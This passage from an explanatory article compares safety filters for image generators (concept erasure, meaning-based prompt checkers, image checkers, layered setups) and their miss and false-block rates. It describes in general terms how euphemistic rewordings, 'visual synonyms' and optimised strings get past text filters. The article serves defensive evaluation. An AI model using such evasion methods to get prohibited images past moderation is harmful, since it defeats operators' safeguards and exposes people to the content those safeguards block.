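Erasure also affects harmless pictures. AdvUnlearn resisted the attacks nearly as well as Distorting Embedding Space but had the lowest CLIP score in the table. When Ahn and Jung extended their method to violence, hate and other categories, the share of unsafe pictures from I2P fell from 30.1% to 1.9%, but the CLIP score dropped further, to 24.90. Erasing more categories seems to make the generator a little worse at following ordinary requests.

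### Defences aimed at meaning

Several systems try to identify a prompt's meaning regardless of its wording. GuardT2I uses a language model to translate the encoder's embedding of the prompt back into readable text, then checks that text. If a meaningless string has an embedding close to "a man with an umbrella", the translation should mention an umbrella, which even a simple filter could block. This is a sensible defence against nonsense prompts, but it should help less with fluent rewriting, because "a scarlet canopy on a stick" may come back as much the same phrase.

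*Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes VALOR, which combines three checks. The first looks for listed words, the second compares the prompt's embedding with those of known unsafe phrases, and the third looks for concepts that are unacceptable only in combination. A service that allowed umbrellas in the street but not in theatres could use the third check to flag prompts close to both "umbrella" and "theatre".

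VALOR also analyses a prompt's grammar to find prohibitions. Given the innocent prompt "Umbrellas are forbidden here", a generator that handles negation badly may still draw an umbrella. A language model rewrites any prompt that fails a check, and if the resulting picture still looks unsafe, VALOR regenerates it with an instruction to make it a harmless illustration.

On I2P's sexual prompts, VALOR raised the share of safe pictures from 67.9% to 92.7%. RECE, a concept-erasure method, reached 92.9%, so VALOR's extra checks gave it no safety advantage over RECE in that test. VALOR did better on ordinary captions, where it kept the unprotected generator's CLIP score of 24.65 while RECE scored 23.40. VALOR's language model added 0.6 to 2.5 seconds per prompt.

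Zhao and colleagues tested VALOR with each check removed in turn. Without the comparison of meaning, the share of unsafe prompts that VALOR missed rose from 11.2% to 16.6% and its false-positive rate fell from 6.5% to 4.6%, as one would expect after removing a useful but imperfect check. But the false-positive rate rose to 7.2% without the word list and to 8.5% without the check for combinations. A system that flags a prompt whenever any one check does can't produce more false positives with fewer checks, so something else must have changed between the runs. The smaller differences in this experiment are therefore weak evidence of what each check contributes.

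*Disciplined Diffusion* compares a prompt with both harmful and harmless examples. If the prompt looks suspicious, the system generates a trial picture, disturbs one patch at a time, and measures which patches made the picture resemble the prohibited concept. It then returns the picture with those patches blurred. If umbrellas were prohibited, for example, a picture of a man in the rain would come back with only the umbrella blurred. The filter's limits are harder to map because the user never receives a simple yes or no.

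The preprint reports that this removed 96.7% to 99.7% of detected nudity on four sets of prompts. But in a test of different thresholds, a separate image checker found that 14% to 24% of the prompts still produced harmful pictures. For one set of prompts, the removal rate is 99.5% in the main comparison but 92.8% in the test of the system's components. The blurring also depends on the first stage flagging the prompt. A euphemism that doesn't look suspicious as text goes straight to the generator, and the user gets the picture unblurred.

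*AEGIS* (2026) deals most directly with look-alikes, which it calls visual synonyms. These prompts have wording unrelated to a prohibited request but produce much the same picture, like the one about a man holding a giant red toadstool over his head in a storm. According to *AEGIS*, existing defences either miss such prompts or suppress the shared visual features so broadly that they spoil harmless pictures too. For example, a generator that avoids anything red and domed will draw toadstools badly.

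The generator's attention heads determine which parts of the prompt influence which parts of the picture, and some of the same heads were active for explicit prompts and for visual synonyms. *AEGIS* therefore intervenes in those heads during generation, adapting to each prompt rather than always suppressing the same features. If the finding holds up, defenders can monitor something that changes less than the wording does. But a toadstool and an umbrella presumably share many of these heads too, so the main difficulty is still telling a disguised request from an innocent one.

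### Checking the finished picture

An image checker sees only the picture, so two prompts that produce the same picture must get the same verdict, however they are worded.

Jin and colleagues compared seven image checkers on 5,439 harmful and 6,000 harmless pictures from ten generators. People had labelled all of them.

| Image checker | Harmful pictures caught | Harmless pictures blocked |
|---|---|---|
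| Q16 | 41.0% | 6.4% |
| Multihead Detector | 53.5% | 4.2% |
| Multihead Detector, fine-tuned | 54.7% | 5.8% |
| Azure | 21.4% | 0.1% |
| OpenAI moderation | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Llava Guard | 44.9% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 2.9% |

GPT-4o was far ahead of the other checkers and raised fewer false alarms than all but the two commercial services, which blocked very little. Those services may have followed narrower rules. The prompts behind the harmful pictures came from a collection that included copyright infringement and disinformation, and a moderation tool isn't meant to flag a cartoon character if its own rules allow one. GPT-4o can work from a description of the rules, which may explain some of its lead. T2I-RiskyPrompt found that a detector did better when it used written reasons for each label, which is consistent with this explanation.

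Most of the harmful pictures came from ordinary prompts, and Jin and colleagues don't break down the results by kind of rewording. The claim that wording doesn't affect image checkers is therefore based on how they work, not on this experiment. Testing it would require generating pictures from the same requests in plain, euphemistic and optimised form, then comparing the checker's miss rates on the pictures that people consider prohibited.

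Checking the picture also takes longer. The three small classifiers needed 0.14 to 0.21 seconds per picture, and Llava Guard needed 12.6 seconds.

### When two layers miss the same thing

If the prompt checker misses a share $m_p$ of prohibited requests, and the image checker misses a share $m_{i\mid p}$ of the pictures from those missed requests, the combined miss rate is

$$m_p\times m_{i\mid p}.$$

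This assumes that every missed request produces a prohibited picture, so it is a pessimistic estimate for rewordings that often lose the scene.

GPT-4o-mini with examples missed 23.4% of prohibited prompts in Jin and colleagues' test, and GPT-4o missed 13.6% of harmful pictures. If their errors are independent, 3.2% would get past both. The combined rate could be higher, because pictures from the prompts that got through may be harder to judge than the average harmful picture.

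The invented figures below reproduce the same two averages with a mixture of obvious and borderline requests. Within each group, the errors are independent.

| Requests | Share of all | Prompt checker misses | Image checker misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 80% | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Borderline | 20% | 77% | 48% | 37% |
| All | 100% | 23.4% | 13.6% | 7.8% |

The combined miss rate is now 7.8%, more than twice the 3.2% found by multiplying the two checkers' average miss rates. Nearly all of these misses come from the borderline fifth of the requests. In the worst case, the prompt checker would miss everything the image checker misses, and the combined rate would be 13.6%.

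Both layers can also fail on the same prompt when they share a blind spot. If the operator forgets to say whether the umbrella ban covers parasols, a language model that checks the prompt and another that checks the picture may both let parasols through. Two text checks are likely to share more blind spots than a text check and an image check, because one good euphemism can get past both text checks. An image check is a particularly good second layer against semantic rewriting because it doesn't use the prompt's wording.

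It does little for rules against deception, which depend on facts outside the picture.

### The cost to harmless users

GuardT2I missed fewer of the substitutions in Qi and colleagues' test than any commercial filter, but it also blocked many harmless captions. It caught 73.7% of Substitution A prompts and blocked 72.8% of one set of harmless captions, so it was barely better at telling them apart than a filter that blocks prompts at random. The threshold may have been unsuitable for captions. Even so, GuardT2I's average miss rate of 5.9% in Ahn and Jung's test is hard to interpret without the matching false-positive rate.

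When prohibited requests are rare, even a decent filter can block far more harmless requests than prohibited ones. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 0.5% ask for something prohibited, and its prompt checker catches 77% of those and wrongly blocks 7% of the rest. The checker's rates are roughly those of GPT-4o-mini with examples. It stops 3,850 of the 5,000 prohibited requests but also 69,650 of the 995,000 harmless ones, so only about one in 19 blocked prompts is prohibited.

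The table compares this checker with three other arrangements. The image checker uses GPT-4o's rates from the experiment above. The "cautious" prompt checker uses the rates of OpenAI's moderation tool, which caught 43.8% of prohibited prompts and wrongly blocked 0.14% of harmless ones in Jin and colleagues' test. All the figures assume that errors are independent and that every prohibited request produces a prohibited picture.

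| Arrangement | Prohibited pictures that get through | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt checker alone | 1,150 | 69,650 |
| Image checker alone | 680 | 28,855 |
| Prompt checker, then image checker | 156 | 96,485 |
| Cautious prompt checker, then image checker | 382 | 30,208 |

The image checker alone stops more prohibited pictures than the prompt checker alone and blocks fewer harmless requests. Putting the prompt checker in front of the image checker stops another 524 prohibited pictures but blocks 67,630 more harmless requests, or 129 for each additional picture stopped. Using the cautious prompt checker instead stops 298 more pictures than the image checker alone and blocks 1,353 more harmless requests, or about 4.5 for each additional picture stopped. For most kinds of content, a cautious prompt checker followed by a good image checker seems the better choice. For the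 most serious material, an operator might reasonably accept blocking 129 harmless requests to stop each additional picture.

These rates won't transfer exactly to a real service, because false positives depend heavily on the kind of text. An operator would need to measure them on the service's own traffic. The calculation also treats every wrong block as equally bad, but SafeGuider, VALOR and *Disciplined Diffusion* reduce the harm of each mistake by returning an altered picture, which is less annoying than a refusal when the prompt was harmless.

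### What deployed services do

The figures in OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 allow a rough estimate of how much its layered filters catch. They blocked 21.9% of the test prompts and would have let a prohibited picture through for 1.09%. If every blocked request would otherwise have led to a prohibited picture, the layers together caught

$$\frac{21.9}{21.9+1.09}\approx 95\%.$$

The true share is lower if some of the blocks were unnecessary. An outside researcher also can't tell from the two percentages how much each layer contributed, or whether the requests that got through were euphemistic, misspelt or borderline. They would need results for each layer and each kind of rewording to know whether the text checks or the image check most needed improving.

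A European Union ban on AI-generated intimate imagery applies from 2 December 2026. It covers what images show, regardless of how the prompt is worded, so a provider that relies only on a keyword list will probably struggle to comply.
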